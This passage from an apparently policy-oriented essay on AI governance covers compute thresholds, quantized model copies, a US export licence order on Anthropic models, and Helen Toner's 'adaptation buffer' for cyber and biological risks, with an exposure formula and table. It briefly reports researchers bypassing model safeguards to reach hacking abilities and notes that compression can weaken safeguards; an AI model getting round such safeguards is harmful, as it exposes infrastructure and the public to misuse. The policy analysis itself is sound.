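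**Compressed copies** are a smaller problem, because rounding the weights to 4 bits doesn't change how much compute was used to train them, and a compute threshold can still cover the smaller file. A threshold based on file size would not, since compression cuts Mistral Large 4 from 2.1 TB to 525 GB. The export rule explicitly covered certain quantized and fine-tuned copies. But Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance reported by Help Net Security, that compression can weaken a model's built-in safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. A safety test of the original therefore doesn't show that the compressed copy is safe.

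Regulators can control particular models instead of relying on compute. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order followed reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the models' full hacking abilities, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off the models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions that month (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). The order targeted ability directly, but it was an unpublished letter sent days after the models' release, so other developers couldn't have known in advance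 what would trigger such an order.

Compute works better for deciding who must test a model than for deciding whether the model is dangerous. Rules could require developers above a compute threshold to test their models before release, and the results could determine any further restrictions. Regulators would also need the power to require tests from developers below the threshold, which the EU's designation procedure partly provides. Otherwise the rules would not cover distilled models or new developers that train efficiently.

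### Preventing spread and preparing for it

Nuclear nonproliferation is the obvious model for keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, nonproliferation has required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military action, and it was enforceable partly because weapons need enriched uranium. Training a frontier model has a similar bottleneck because it takes thousands of chips, but running a small downloaded model has no such bottleneck.

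Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made the best-known case for a different approach in 2025. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government can track the most advanced models by watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But a model needs only a fixed level of ability to help a novice make a known virus, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, so that enforcement becomes both less effective and more invasive, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in its soil.

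Toner proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. For cyberattacks, governments could help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, and developers could build the newest models into defensive software. For biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She also supports limited efforts to delay the spread, such as keeping the newest models closed for a time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

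She doesn't claim that this will always work. The buffer may be too short if several new dangers arrive at once or if infrastructure operators are very slow to change.

Suppose a developer releases a closed model with a new hacking ability, and open-weight models match it 4 to 7 months later. If protecting the important systems takes 12 months and the work starts on the day of release, some systems will still be exposed for 5 to 8 months after the ability spreads.

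Not every system is exposed for that whole period. If protection grows evenly from nothing to complete over T months, the total exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{(T - L - n - d)^2}{2T}$$

L is the lag, n is how many months' notice defenders get before release, and d is how many months prevention delays the spread. The result is in months of full exposure, so 1 means one month with nothing protected. If the bracket is zero or less, defenders finish in time.

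| Plan | Months before protection is complete (lag of 4, lag of 7) | Exposure (lag of 4, lag of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts at release | 8, 5 | 2.7, 1.0 |
| Three months' notice, or three months' extra delay | 5, 2 | 1.0, 0.2 |
| Work takes 9 months instead of 12 | 5, 2 | 1.4, 0.2 |
| Three months' notice and three months' extra delay | 2, none | 0.2, none |

Three months' notice helps defenders as much as a three-month delay, and it is easier to arrange because the original developer can give notice on its own, while a delay requires every capable developer to keep its weights closed. GPT-4 finished training about seven months before its release. With that much notice, defenders would finish about a month late under the shorter lag and early under the longer one. Notice is useful only if defenders can start work, so they may need a description of the new ability or early access to the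 model. Protecting the most important systems first would reduce the harm further. None of this helps against a state that steals the weights, because the state doesn't have to wait for the lag to pass.

If the danger is instead biological and defence takes 36 months, adding 3 months to a 4-month lag reduces exposure by only 18 percent, compared with 61 percent in the hacking example. This small benefit is a reason for much stronger prevention, but prevention would have to hold for another 29 to 32 months after the lag ends. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $460,000 by month 36. Governments would then have to restrain far more actors than the few companies that could afford the original run.

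For biological weapons, it therefore makes sense to withhold the weights for as long as possible and use the time to block other steps in making a weapon. DNA screening can stop someone who has the model but not the materials, though it will help less if Amodei is right that common materials may be enough. Protective equipment can be ready sooner than a new vaccine. Toner judged in 2025 that there was already clear warning of models that help novices create known pathogens, and that the time to prepare for them had therefore already begun.

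A policy of withholding weights would also have to apply in more than one country. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would need to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too.
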